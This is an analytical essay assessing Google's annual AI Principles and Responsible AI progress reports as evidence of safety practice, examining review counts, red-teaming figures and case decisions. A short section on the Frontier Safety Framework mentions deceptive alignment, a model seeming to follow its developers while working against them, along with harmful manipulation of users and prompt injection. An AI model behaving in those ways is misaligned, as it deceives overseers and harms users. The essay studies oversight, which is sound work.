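# Google's Annual AI Principles and Responsible AI Progress Reports as Evidence of Safety Practice

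## The reports, the principles behind them, and what makes a disclosure evidence

Google's AI progress reports describe how the company applies its AI Principles, a statement it issued in June 2018 of what its AI work should achieve and avoid. Google published the first report in 2019 and the seventh in February 2026. It called them "AI Principles Progress Updates" until 2025, when it renamed them "Responsible AI Progress Reports". They cover staff training, research, software tools, policy work, and the internal reviews in which Google employees decide whether a project may go ahead.

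People outside a large AI company see little of how it decides what to release, so a regulator, customer or journalist who wants to know whether Google is careful will eventually turn to one of these reports. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google promised "consistent transparency" about how it puts the principles into practice. Governments also receive this material through a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's work on AI and is hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In April 2025 the OECD published Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The first two sentences of Google's answer there on how it classifies AI risk also appear, word for word, in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Both descriptions come from Google, so the repetition does not confirm that they are accurate.

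### The 2018 principles

The principles consist of two lists. The first sets seven objectives against which Google assesses a project, and Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, the first report in the series, reprints them in a box. In paraphrase, AI should:

1. benefit society, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks;
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or political belief;
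3. be safe, which calls for cautious design, testing in constrained settings and monitoring where appropriate;
4. be accountable to people, who should have chances to give feedback, get explanations, appeal and keep control;
5. have privacy safeguards in its design;
6. meet high standards of scientific work;
7. be available for uses that fit the other principles, so that Google limits harmful or abusive applications.

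The second list contains four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

These exclusions are less firm than they sound. Under the one on overall harm, Google can still proceed with a risky project if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, which nearly repeats the first objective. The weapons exclusion covers technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, so a general-purpose tool that an army happens to buy may not be covered. Google conceded in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and its staff were piloting a framework to help reviewers decide. In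 the 2023 edition, Google printed a longer text of the principles and warned that the list of exclusions might evolve, as it did when Google rewrote the principles in February 2025.

An outsider therefore cannot tell from the 2018 text which projects Google would refuse. The principles leave nearly every hard case to the judgment of the people who apply them, so it matters a good deal who those people are.

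### Who reviews a project

An AI Principles review is an internal assessment of a project, product, dataset or deal against the principles. In 2018, Google founded a central Responsible Innovation team of about half a dozen full-time employees to run these reviews.

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes how the company reviews projects. Any employee can ask for a review, and the central team also searches research projects and customer deals for those with heightened risk. Reviewers check each project against the principles and look for precedents in earlier cases. If they find a problem, they may consult specialists about how to reduce it, and the product team adjusts its plans. The central team then decides how to proceed. If a case is especially difficult or could affect several products, it goes to a council of senior executives, who can order significant changes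 or stop the project. The decision can become a case study for later reviewers.

A year later, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) grouped everyone involved into three tiers. The bottom tier consists of the product teams, which include specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse on Google's services).

The middle tier consists of dedicated review bodies, including the Responsible Innovation team and committees for particular parts of the business. Google created the Health Ethics Committee in 2020, and its members include bioethicists, clinicians and lawyers. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, has two committees, one for products that Cloud builds and one for early-stage custom deals with customers. The deals committee has four members, all senior executives, and its decisions must be unanimous. A separate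 Privacy Advisory Council reviews all projects for privacy problems, including projects that don't involve AI.

The top tier is a single committee, the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). Its members are senior executives who run Google's products, research and business, and they take turns serving on it. It handles cases that lower bodies escalate or that are likely to set a precedent, and it makes policies that bind several product areas.

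Google had already described a three-part review structure in a December 2018 blog post, six months after the principles came out. Its parts were different from those in the 2021 description: the Responsible Innovation team, a group of senior experts from across Alphabet (Google's parent company), and a council of senior executives. Product teams did not count as a layer of review in 2018. The Responsible Innovation team is therefore at the bottom in the 2018 description and in the middle in the 2021 one, but this does not mean that Google promoted it.

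In both versions, people inside Google make the decisions. Google consults outside experts on some cases, but neither description gives an outsider a vote. The 2021 edition includes a diagram of the routes a case can take, but Google published no figures that year for how many cases each tier settled.

### Seven editions and their dates

Only the two most recent editions carry a publication date, so readers have to infer the dates of the other five from their contents. The first describes the principles as a year old, which places it in mid-2019. The 2020 edition cites research from October of that year, so it dates from late 2020 at the earliest. The 2021 edition mentions a software release from November 2021. The 2022 edition refers to AI risk standards that the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization were to publish "early next year". The 2023 edition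 mentions the European Union's political agreement on the AI Act, which negotiators reached in December 2023.

Google also calls the 2023 document the fifth edition, which is consistent with one report a year from 2019 to 2023. The February 2025 report is then the sixth, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) the seventh.

| Edition | Title | Published | Period covered | Length | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
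| 2019 | *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* | Undated; mid-2019 | June 2018 to mid-2019 | 20 pages | None |
| 2020 | *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* | Undated; late 2020 at the earliest | Mid-2019 to late 2020 | 22 pages | None |
| 2021 | *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* | Undated; November 2021 at the earliest | 2021 | 18 pages | None |
| 2022 | *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* | Undated; late 2022 | 2022 | 38 pages before the end notes | Introduction unsigned |
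| 2023 (the "5th edition") | *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* | Undated; December 2023 at the earliest | 2023 | 40 pages before the appendix | Introduction unsigned |
| February 2025 | *Responsible AI Progress Report* | February 2025 | Mainly 2024 | 17 pages | Laurie Richardson |
| February 2026 | *Progress Report* (Google's announcement adds "Responsible AI") | February 2026 | Mainly 2025 | 16 pages | Laurie Richardson |

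The reports cover periods of different lengths. The first edition covers twelve months, but the 2020 edition reaches back to mid-2019, so a figure for work done "since our last report" may span nearly a year and a half. If such figures are plotted as annual totals, they will show growth that is partly due to the longer reporting period.

Google's labels cause more confusion than the missing dates. The company announced the February 2025 document in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, whose subtitle calls it "Our 2024 report". The press repeated the label. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*, for instance, presents the document as the progress report for 2024. A year later, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) labelled the next edition by its year of publication instead. The labels therefore jump from 2024 to 2026,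 and readers could look for a 2025 report that does not exist. Going by publication dates creates an apparent gap in 2024. No year's work is missing from the series, and citing the last two editions by month and year of publication avoids both mistakes.

Google's corporate website does not settle the matter either. Its list of corporate publications, *Reports*, includes the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions but no later ones, and calls each an "AI Principles Progress Report", a title that none of the three documents uses.

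Sources differ on who signed the latest edition. The foreword ends with the name of Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, who also signed the 2025 report. AI Magazine (2026) credits the foreword to both Richardson and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Both names appear on the blog post that announced the report, which may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters little, because a signature does not certify any figure in the report. It does identify an executive who answers for the document, which the first three editions did not do.

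Several other documents resemble editions but may not be editions. The December 2018 post has an early count of reviews and the first account of the review structure, but Google dates its annual reporting from 2019, and a 2023 count of five editions is too low to include the post. It is still worth reading beside the first edition. In the post, Google promised an external advisory group to complement its internal reviewers. By mid-2019, Google said that it had not consulted enough about this council's role and membership, and that the council could not work as the company had hoped.

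Google also publishes blog posts about responsible AI between reports, some tied to events such as its developer conference. These posts announce particular measures and are not part of the numbered series.

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) is the document most likely to be mistaken for an annual report, but it is best treated as supporting material. Google calls it a paper, says it builds on the earlier annual reports, and later gave the label "2024 report" to the February 2025 document. The 23-page paper, from May 2024, sets out a "lifecycle approach" to AI that divides responsible development into four phases: research, design, govern and share. It is easy to confuse with the reports because Richardson signed it, it covers much the same ground, and it appeared in a year that seems to have no report.

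### Frontier risk, in brief

The two latest editions use terms that the 2018 principles lack, including "frontier risk". This means severe harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause or enable, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems. It differs from the unfair bias and privacy problems that fill the early reports mainly because its scale is larger and much of it has not happened yet.

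Google DeepMind's protocol for detecting and reducing such risks is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), first published in May 2024, after the first five editions of the annual report. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are thresholds at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without mitigation. A model can reach a CCL before it has harmed anyone, and testing is meant to detect this early enough to add safeguards.

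In its submission to the OECD, Google distinguished CCLs for misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, from CCLs for deceptive alignment, where the model might appear to follow its developers' aims while working against them. In the 2026 edition, Google reported a new CCL for harmful manipulation, which covers a model's ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in direct conversation, in ways someone could exploit to cause harm on a severe scale.

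### Five tests for a disclosure

Google writes these reports about itself and chooses what goes into them. This limits what the reports can prove, though it is no reason to think them false. A statement in a company's report is evidence of careful practice to the extent that a careless company would have had trouble making it. Any company can call its approach rigorous, so that claim is almost no evidence either way. A dated account of turning down a line of business is stronger evidence, because employees and customers could contradict it if it were false.

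Five questions help separate the two sorts of statement: is the claim specific, is it complete, can it be compared from year to year, does it include bad results, and can an outsider check it? A claim may do well on only one of these. In February 2025 Google reported that one of its teams had carried out more than 150 red teaming exercises, which deliberately try to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The number is specific enough, but Google did not say over what period the team ran the exercises or what it found.

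A specific claim is valuable as evidence because it could be shown to be wrong. In the 2021 edition, Google reports that a Cloud committee reviewed products for judging creditworthiness in 2019, concluded that they could disadvantage people by gender or race, and reaffirmed its view in mid-2020. Cloud then paused development of custom AI systems for this purpose, and the pause was still in force when the report came out. A 2021 contract for Google to develop such a system for a bank would cast serious doubt on the claim.

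Even a claim as solid as that one may have been chosen from many because it makes Google look good, so completeness needs a separate test. In the first edition, Google described three of the hundreds of reviews it had conducted. After these reviews, it published a research paper on speech synthesis but withheld the code, launched an online repository of AI components with added safeguards, and corrected gendered translations in Google Translate. All three projects went ahead in some form. The cases show something about how reviewers reason, but three examples that Google chose itself cannot show how often reviewers reject a project.

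Figures are much more useful when they can be compared across years, but this requires the definition and the period to stay the same. Google's count of its own research papers illustrates the problem. Google listed 79 papers on ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security in the first edition and added more than 200 in the second. By late 2021 it put the total at more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. In May 2024 it counted more than 300 papers on "Responsible AI" since 2012, and it repeated the figure of 300 the following February. The new period started six years earlier and ended more than two years later, yet the total was about 200 lower. Presumably Google had adopted a narrower definition, but neither document explained the change, so readers cannot tell from the later figure whether the company's research on the subject grew or shrank.

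Companies volunteer good news readily, so an unfavourable finding is more informative than a favourable one. In the 2022 report, for example, Google said that Imagen, its text-to-image model, tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes. It gave these biases among its reasons for not releasing the model. The disclosure deserves credit, though perhaps not full credit, because Imagen was not yet public and Google could present the flaw as proof of its own caution. Admitting a comparable fault in a product that millions of people already used would have done the company more harm, and so would have been stronger evidence.

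The last test is whether someone outside Google could find out that a claim is false. Google commissioned a human rights assessment of its Celebrity Recognition service, which identifies famous faces in professional video, from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility. In the 2020 edition, Google listed the main recommendations, including a narrow definition of "celebrity", access for vetted customers only and a way for celebrities to opt out, and said the product team had adopted them. It also linked to the nonprofit's own page on the assessment. Google chose the assessor, which is a limitation, but a reader can compare the two accounts and check whether Google turns away unvetted customers.

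In its February 2025 report, Google wrote that safety evaluations of Gemma, a family of models it releases for outside developers to use, produced results "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies". The evaluations covered child safety and large-scale harms, among other things. Google did not state the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell what result would have counted as a failure.

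## Counting the reviews

The number of AI Principles reviews is the closest thing in Google's reports to a measure of how much checking the company does. Six Google documents give such a figure: the December 2018 blog post, four of the annual editions, and the 2022 blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. All six figures are rounded, none has an upper limit, and two count projects instead of reviews.

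| Document | Figure | What Google counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 post | More than 100 | Reviews of projects, products and deals | June to December 2018 |
| 2019 edition | "Hundreds" | AI-related projects | Mid-2018 to mid-2019 |
| 2020 edition | "Hundreds" | AI-related projects | Since the 2019 edition |
| 2021 edition | No total | – | – |
| 2022 post | "Thousands" | AI Principles reviews | 2019 to 2022 |
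| 2022 edition | "Hundreds" | Reviews by the central team | 2022 |
| 2023 edition | More than 500 | AI Principles reviews | 2023 |
| February 2025 report | No total | – | – |
| February 2026 report | No total | – | – |

Google's other yearly blog posts on the principles, from 2019, 2020 and 2021, contain no totals, and neither does the January 2023 post announcing the 2022 edition.

### What each figure covers

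Google's first figure is the clearest, at more than 100 reviews in the six months after it issued the principles. VentureBeat reported the number the same day but took it from Google's post, so its coverage is not a second source.

In the next two editions, Google counted projects instead of reviews. The 2019 edition covers the year from June 2018, so its "hundreds" of projects presumably include those behind the first 100 reviews, and adding the two figures would count some work twice. Because the 2020 figure covers a longer period and is also given as "hundreds", readers cannot tell whether the amount of reviewing rose or fell.

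In 2021 Google reported, without giving numbers, that reviews and consultations had increased on three subjects: surveillance, synthetic media (images, audio or video generated by AI) and affective technologies, which deal with human emotion. Because Google combined reviews with consultations, which are less formal, reviews alone may not have increased.

The 2022 edition resumed counting reviews, but only those by the central team. Cloud, Health, and Devices and Services had their own versions of the process, and the figure presumably excludes their reviews. It does include reviews of datasets and proposals for future applications, so some of the reviews concerned work that was far from launch.

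Google gave its most specific annual figure for 2023, when it said it had "more than doubled" its reviews to more than 500. Most of them concerned turning generative AI research models into products and features. Google did not name the reviewing team beside the figure, but OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* credits the central Responsible Innovation team. If that is right, the 2022 and 2023 figures at least cover reviews by the same team.

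Later reports give no totals. The February 2026 report describes where reviews take place. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications go through launch software, central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. The closest the report comes to a number is the phrase "our many application launches".

Google has not explained why it stopped publishing totals. By 2023 it was folding AI reviews into its general risk management system, which may have made separate AI Principles reviews harder to count. That would be a fair reason to drop the old figure, but a less convincing one for publishing no replacement, since a company that sends its launches through shared software can presumably count them.

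### Working out the 2022 total

Google never gave an exact total for 2022, but it claimed to have more than doubled the number in 2023, so the 2022 total must be less than half the 2023 total. That means at most 250 reviews in 2022 if Google carried out 501 in 2023, and at most 299 if it carried out 599. "Hundreds" suggests at least 200, so the two editions are consistent if the 2022 total was between 200 and 299.

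This depends on reading "more than 500" as "fewer than 600". The reading is reasonable, because a company with 600 reviews to report would probably have said so. But Google gave no upper limit, so no firm bound follows from its wording. If it had carried out 900 reviews in 2023, the 2022 total could have been as high as 449, and "hundreds" would still have been true.

In 2018, Google conducted more than 100 reviews in half a year, a pace of more than 200 a year, with about half a dozen full-time staff on the central team. If the 2022 total was in the likely range, below 300, the pace had risen by less than half in four years, although by then more than 200 employees worked full-time on putting responsible AI into practice, according to the 2022 blog post. The comparison is rough because the 2018 count included customer deals, which Cloud later sent to its own committee, and because Google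 did not say how many of the 200 were reviewers.

The 2022 post is harder to reconcile with the rest. In it, Google wrote that reviewers could draw on lessons from "thousands" of AI Principles reviews since 2019, which means at least 2,000. Even if the post counted a full year's reviews for 2022, and that year's total was 299, Google would have had to conduct about 1,700 reviews from 2019 to 2021, or nearly 570 a year. The number of reviews would then have fallen by about half in 2022, and the doubling in 2023 would have done little more than restore the earlier level.

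Google was probably counting different things, although a drop of that size is possible. The "thousands" may include reviews by the Cloud and Health committees, and perhaps informal consultations, while the "hundreds" in the 2022 edition cover the central team alone. Repeat reviews of the same project would help explain how "hundreds" of projects in 2019 and 2020 became "thousands" of reviews, but not the gap with 2022 and 2023, because Google was counting reviews in both of those years.

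If the definition changed once, it may have changed again in 2023, when Google was building its AI reviews into a company-wide check on products before launch. A broader definition would have raised the count even if reviewers had done no extra work. Some real growth is still plausible, since Google was putting generative AI into many of its products that year. The published figures do not show how much of the doubling came from real growth.

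The same 2022 post contains two growth rates without starting numbers. Reviews that led teams to write a model card or a data card (a similar document for a dataset) rose by 68 per cent in a year, and consultations with Google's product fairness testers rose by 100 per cent. A rise of 68 per cent could mean going from 25 reviews to 42, or from 250 to 420, so the percentages show that Google was doing more of both things but not how much it was doing.

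### A total without a denominator

Google has never published how many AI projects it runs or how many AI products and features it launches in a year, so even with an exact count of reviews, nobody outside the company could work out what share it reviews. Five hundred reviews would be thorough if Google had 500 launches a year, but not if it had 20,000.

For most of the period, Google probably gave formal reviews to well under all of its projects, because reviews were not automatic. According to the 2020 edition, Google reserved them for projects in sensitive fields, or where the ethical problems or remedies were less clear-cut. In its 2021 blog post, Google encouraged employees to apply for a review, and a year later it wrote that a team "can request" one before launch. The central team also looked for risky projects itself, and Google described its choice of what to review in 2022 as risk-based.

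Reviewing projects selectively is reasonable, since a spelling feature needs less scrutiny than a medical tool. Google also gave examples of responsible work at YouTube, Photos and Gboard, its keyboard app, that did not come out of formal reviews. But selection makes the total harder to interpret, because a small number could mean either that reviewers chose well or that risky projects never reached them. A reader would need to know something about the unreviewed projects to tell which.

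The total is also higher than the number of projects Google examined, because one project can have many reviews. LaMDA, an early chatbot model, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the 2022 edition. If every project had that many, 500 reviews would cover only about 45 projects. Most projects probably had far fewer, but Google has not published an average. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* nevertheless described the 2023 figure as a review of "over 500 internal projects".

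Google presented the eleven reviews as evidence of care over a model that could be unfair or inaccurate, or that people might mistake for something human. The model may have needed repeated review because it kept changing and being put to new uses, or because earlier reviews had left problems unsolved. Google did not say what each review examined, so readers cannot tell from the number which explanation is right or whether eleven reviews is a good sign.

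Reviews also differ in size. Google has used the word "review" for its examination of a research paper on fooling deepfake detectors, a face recognition feature in a home device, and a dataset of translated Wikipedia biographies. These presumably took very different amounts of work, but each would add at least one to the total. Google does not report how long reviews last or how many people take part. Its fairness testers once spent nine months advising researchers on a dataset of physical landmarks. Google called this work a consultation, so the review total may not include it.

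The number of reviews could rise because reviewers do less work on each case. In 2021 Google was piloting guidelines on surveillance, synthetic media and affective technologies, partly to achieve a "higher-throughput" process. Good guidelines might let reviewers work faster without missing anything, though they might also encourage box-ticking. A falling number could also be a sign of progress. After several reviews of text-to-speech projects, senior executives set a company-wide policy, and a clear policy should leave reviewers fewer cases to debate.

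### Whether Google reviews every generative AI project

For generative AI, Google did appear to give the share of projects it reviewed. "We conduct AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects," Google wrote in the 2023 edition. If that is literally true and Google carried out fewer than 600 reviews in 2023, it had fewer than 600 generative AI projects to review that year, because each needed at least one review. The number would be lower still, because some reviews concerned other kinds of AI and some projects must have had more than one review.

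Google did not define "project", so it is unclear whether a few hundred is a believable count. The figure is plausible if a project is a product or major feature being prepared for public release, but it looks far too low if the word includes every prototype and research experiment, because Google described itself as adding AI to all of its products and services.

The claim might also be true because "review" has a broad meaning. Google described a pre-launch process that compares early product designs with legal requirements, technical standards and the AI Principles, and some product areas ran their own specialised reviews. A brief check of either kind could count towards "all" without being among the 500. Google also said it paid "particular focus" to certain areas, such as health, finance and biometrics, which suggests that projects elsewhere received a lighter review.

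An older commitment is easier to test. In 2021 the Advanced Technology Review Council decided that Google should not launch any large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, without a full AI Principles review. Launches are public, so an outsider can list the models the rule covered. OODA Loop reports that Bard, Google's first widely available chatbot, was reviewed. An outsider can't tell whether the other models were, because Google publishes no list of completed reviews.

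The published numbers do not contradict the 2023 claim, but they give it little support. Without a list of projects, readers can't tell from the total whether Google missed any. The dates of the reviews would also help, because a review that starts after a team has settled the design and launch date is less useful than one that can still change them.

### Red teaming, papers and questionnaires

The February 2025 and February 2026 reports give other figures instead of review totals. The most substantial are counts of exercises run by the Content Adversarial Red Team. Google reported more than 150 exercises in February 2025 and, a year later, more than 350 "in 2025 alone".

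The first figure is apparently a running total, while the second covers a single year, so dividing one by the other does not give a growth rate. However, the team's activity almost certainly increased. If its running total was below 200 in February 2025, it completed fewer than 200 exercises in every earlier year, even if all 150 took place in 2024. The more than 350 exercises it completed in 2025 were therefore at least 1.75 times its highest previous annual total.

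Comparing the counts assumes that an exercise meant the same thing in both reports, but Google didn't define the term in either. The 2025 exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An exercise can also include more than one attack. Google said in the earlier report that its AI tools let human testers try more attacks, so the exercises may have become larger as well as more numerous.

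More testing does not show that the products became safer. The team might have run more exercises because Google released more products, or riskier ones. To judge safety, a reader would need to know how often the attacks succeeded, how many serious flaws the team found and how many of them Google fixed before launch.

The February 2025 report gives two more figures on a page headed as a summary of Google's "outcomes to date". One is the total of more than 300 research papers, which measures how much Google's researchers published. The report lists 19 recent publications, so readers can look at a sample. Many deal directly with misuse or safety testing, but the list also includes the technical paper for Imagen 3, an image generator, and a policy essay on the opportunity for AI in science. A paper can improve safety if developers act on it, but the total doesn't show how often they do.

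The other figure is 19,000, the number of security professionals who had taken Google's SAIF Risk Self Assessment. This online questionnaire about an organisation's AI systems produces a list of likely security risks and suggested remedies. The figure shows that many people tried a tool Google made, but it gives almost no information about Google's own systems. Google did not report how many of the 19,000 fixed anything afterwards. The February 2026 report repeats neither figure.

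All of these numbers measure activity. A measure of safety would describe how a system behaves or how much harm it causes, and the series contains a few such results. In the 2022 edition, Google reported that translation models that considered surrounding sentences made 67 per cent fewer gender errors than models that translated each sentence separately. The result is narrow, and without the original error rate readers cannot tell how many mistakes remained. It is still better evidence about a system than any number of reviews, because the test could have produced a bad result.

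Google moved towards this kind of evidence in February 2026, when it wrote that Gemini 3, its main AI model at the time, had become less sycophantic and better at resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. In the report, Google gave the number of red team exercises but no figures for the safety improvements it claimed.

### What Microsoft chose to publish

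Microsoft issues a comparable document each year. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, described the latest, from about the start of September 2026, as the company's third. It includes some similar figures. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. A count of partners measures effort, much as Google's count of exercises does.

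Totals of Microsoft's and Google's review cases would not be directly comparable, because the companies have different rules for what becomes a case. Microsoft requires its teams to notify its Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses". According to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, these are uses that could have a significant effect on people or society, for example on someone's physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life. Google relied for years on both employees' requests and searches by its central team. The company with the higher total might simply have a lower threshold for opening a case.

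Microsoft's statements about coverage are more useful. The web version of its latest *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for verifying before release that teams have dealt with the risks. The previous year's edition, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), was more specific about which releases were checked. Microsoft said its oversight included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of models.

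Outsiders can list those models because customers have to know what is on offer. If even one had skipped review, the claim would be false, and an employee or a leaked document could show it. The claim still depends on Microsoft's word that the reviews took place, and it does not show how thorough they were. Its advantage over Google's 2023 sentence about "all generative AI projects" is that outsiders can count the models it covers.

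Google's February 2026 report says that a Google DeepMind forum reviews model launches, which outsiders can list. Application launches are much harder to list, because a launch could be anything from a new product to a button in Gmail, and Google does not say what counts as one.

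## What the reviews decided

Google has never published a breakdown of how its AI Principles reviews ended, so finding out whether the process ever stops anything means collecting the individual decisions that Google chose to describe. The 2019 and 2020 editions describe three cases each, and the 2021 edition contains the most detailed accounts of decisions against a product.

### How a review can end

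In the 2022 edition, Google wrote that reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for "more holistic rework". The list does not include refusal, although senior executives could stop a project. This may only be because reviewers gave advice on launches while executives handled the rare refusals.

The central team adopted an updated method for assessing risk that year. Reviewers multiplied the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They started with the "inherent" risk, the risk before any safeguards, then looked for ways to reduce it. They also weighed the harm of not launching. For example, an AI tool that helps specialists diagnose disease might work less well for some patients, but withholding it could leave others without a diagnosis.

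This is a sensible way to think about a launch, but Google published no scores and no level of risk it would refuse to accept. The new method was supposed to produce "clearer standards of acceptable risk," among other things. Until those standards existed, two reviewers could apply the same formula to the same project and disagree about whether to launch it.

Google came closest to giving an approval rate in the same edition, where it wrote that most reviews ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. That sentence appears in a paragraph about consultations with fairness testers, so it may describe only those consultations. Even if it covers every review, "most" of 250 reviews could mean as few as 126, so there could have been anywhere from 0 to 124 refusals.

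A high approval rate would not show that the reviews were lax, since a review process that sends projects back for changes will eventually approve most of them. How much the reviewers' suggestions changed is more important, and the examples provide a little evidence of that. When researchers built a dataset from translated Wikipedia biographies to test translation software for gender bias, reviewers recommended that they publish a data card, and they published one that anyone can read. According to Google, this was the usual result for datasets and models.

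Other approvals raised more substantial questions. Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use in near real time from satellite images, could be used for surveillance. Reviewers followed a draft framework, examining the technology's purpose, then its users, then the available safeguards, and concluded that the benefit to environmental research outweighed the risk. For Vertex AI Vision, a Google Cloud service for analysing images and video, Cloud's reviewers tested for unfair bias and the team added features to limit the identification of individuals.

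### Facial recognition

In 2018, Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, a service that other companies could build into their own software to identify faces. The Advanced Technology Review Council upheld the proposal on the grounds that Google first had to work through "important technology and policy questions", which Google did not list. The council advised Cloud to develop narrower products instead.

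Google presented this in 2021 as a tough decision that gave up potential business. A year earlier, it had described what was apparently the same decision as a response to customers in several industries who had asked for facial recognition. In that account, the company decided in 2018 to start offering the technology in "certain well-defined situations". The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one reads more like the beginning of a product line than a refusal.

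The first such product was Celebrity Recognition, which the council approved after several years of work. The nonprofit that assessed it had warned that customers might use it for surveillance. Google limited access to vetted media companies and barred customers from adding anyone to the list of celebrities, even for private use. The ban on additions may be the most important restriction, because a customer who could add faces at will would have something close to the general-purpose system that Google had decided not to sell.

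Google also released Face Match, a facial recognition feature that lets the Nest Hub Max, a smart home display with a camera, recognise members of a household and show each of them their own calendar and settings. Reviewers worried that the feature would feel intrusive and that it might work less well for women and people of colour. Google left it off by default, had the device do the matching itself after setup, and tested it repeatedly for bias by gender and skin tone. Owners can check the default setting but not the bias tests, because Google did not give the results.

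The 2018 decision therefore did not rule out all facial recognition, but it is still good evidence, because Cloud has to advertise what it sells and outsiders would have noticed a general-purpose service. In 2020 Google also claimed to have been the first major company to decide against selling such a service. That claim is harder to assess, since a rival could have made the same choice earlier without announcing it.

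### Credit

Google had treated automated credit decisions as a fairness problem since 2017, before the AI Principles existed. In 2019, a Cloud committee decided against a creditworthiness product. During 2020, another committee, which reviewed customer deals, considered several proposals to build custom credit systems and, according to Google, turned down many of them before Cloud paused all such work.

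These are probably the most convincing refusals in the series, because Google was turning away customers who were willing to pay. But Google said only that it had refused "many" of the proposals, not what happened to the rest. A system it had agreed to build before the pause might not have broken the new policy.

The pause was to last until Google could mitigate the risks "appropriately", but Google did not explain what that would take. The 2022 and 2023 editions do not mention the pause, though one sentence in each would have been enough to confirm that it was still in force. In 2023 Google listed finance among the areas where reviewers paid particular attention, but finance includes more than credit, so this doesn't mean that Cloud had resumed the work.

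### Publishing the research, keeping the model

Several decisions concerned research that could help people but also criminals. One 2019 case was a paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from much less data than usual. The system might restore speech to someone who had lost their voice after surgery, but it might also let a fraudster imitate a particular person or get past a voice-activated lock.

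Google decided that the paper was fairly safe to publish. The system needed better recordings than a fraudster could gather from the internet, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. But Google withheld the code and the trained models, which was prudent because further research was likely to remove both limitations.

By 2020, senior executives had turned this into a general policy. Google would use text-to-speech in its products, with the user's consent and privacy and security protections on the device, but would not release the models as open source. The executives worried mainly that someone would use the models to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people.

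A 2020 case also concerned deepfakes. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley had found five ways to fool a leading deepfake detector, and the Google researcher asked for a review before publishing. The paper could help both forgers and people who build detectors. Reviewers let the researchers present it at a workshop, and Google kept the model they had used private.

Outsiders can fairly easily check that Google published the papers but did not release the models. These decisions are weaker evidence of restraint than the credit decisions, though, because a technology company may keep a model to itself for commercial reasons, so Google probably gave up little by withholding these.

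In 2021 the council ruled that no large language model should launch without a full review. This ruling is different because it set a procedure. Google gave no reasons for it, and added that research on these models could continue "cautiously". The ruling's effect depends on what counts as a launch and what makes a review "full", and Google defined neither. Google let the public try LaMDA in 2022 after many reviews, as the ruling required. It has not said whether any language model ever failed one.

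### Imagen and Parti

The decision described in most detail concerns Imagen and Parti, two Google models that generate pictures from written descriptions. It is also the clearest case of Google reversing course.

Reviewers first considered how people might misuse pictures of human beings. Google listed deepfakes, scenes of violence, pornography and harmful stereotypes as risks, so it blocked the models from depicting people at all, even in tests by its own employees. The ban ruled out harmless pictures of people too, but it meant nobody had to judge which ones were harmless.

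Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could depict people. Researchers looking for a narrower rule generated 20,000 synthetic images of faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, which might resemble a real person. An existing Google face classifier worked "well", so the company relaxed the ban to allow pictures of people as long as they contained no photorealistic faces.

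This was a reasonable way to change a safety rule. The researchers identified the risk they cared about most, tested a safeguard against it on a fairly large sample, and only then loosened the restriction. But Google did not report how often the classifier failed. If it missed 1 per cent of photorealistic faces, a service that generated a million of them would let 10,000 through.

Google also did not report whether the classifier worked equally well on all faces. In the same edition, Google cited Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis systems performed substantially worse on women and people of colour. If the classifier had a similar weakness, the filter would have protected some people from deepfakes less well than others.

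The new rule did not address the stereotypes that were one reason Google kept Imagen from the public. The part of the model that interprets written requests had been trained on large amounts of unfiltered web text and had picked up the prejudices in it. Google found social and cultural biases in pictures of activities, events and objects, as well as biases over skin tone and gender, so banning people from the pictures would not have solved the problem. Human judges rated Imagen's pictures more highly when they contained no people, a sign that the model was also worse at drawing people.

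Google decided not to release Imagen without further safeguards. The case study covers both models, but its reasons for withholding one are about Imagen. Google acknowledged that its own tests were small and preliminary, left a thorough study to future work, and noted that researchers had done comparatively little on measuring social bias in image generators. It had therefore not said what result would make Imagen fit for release.

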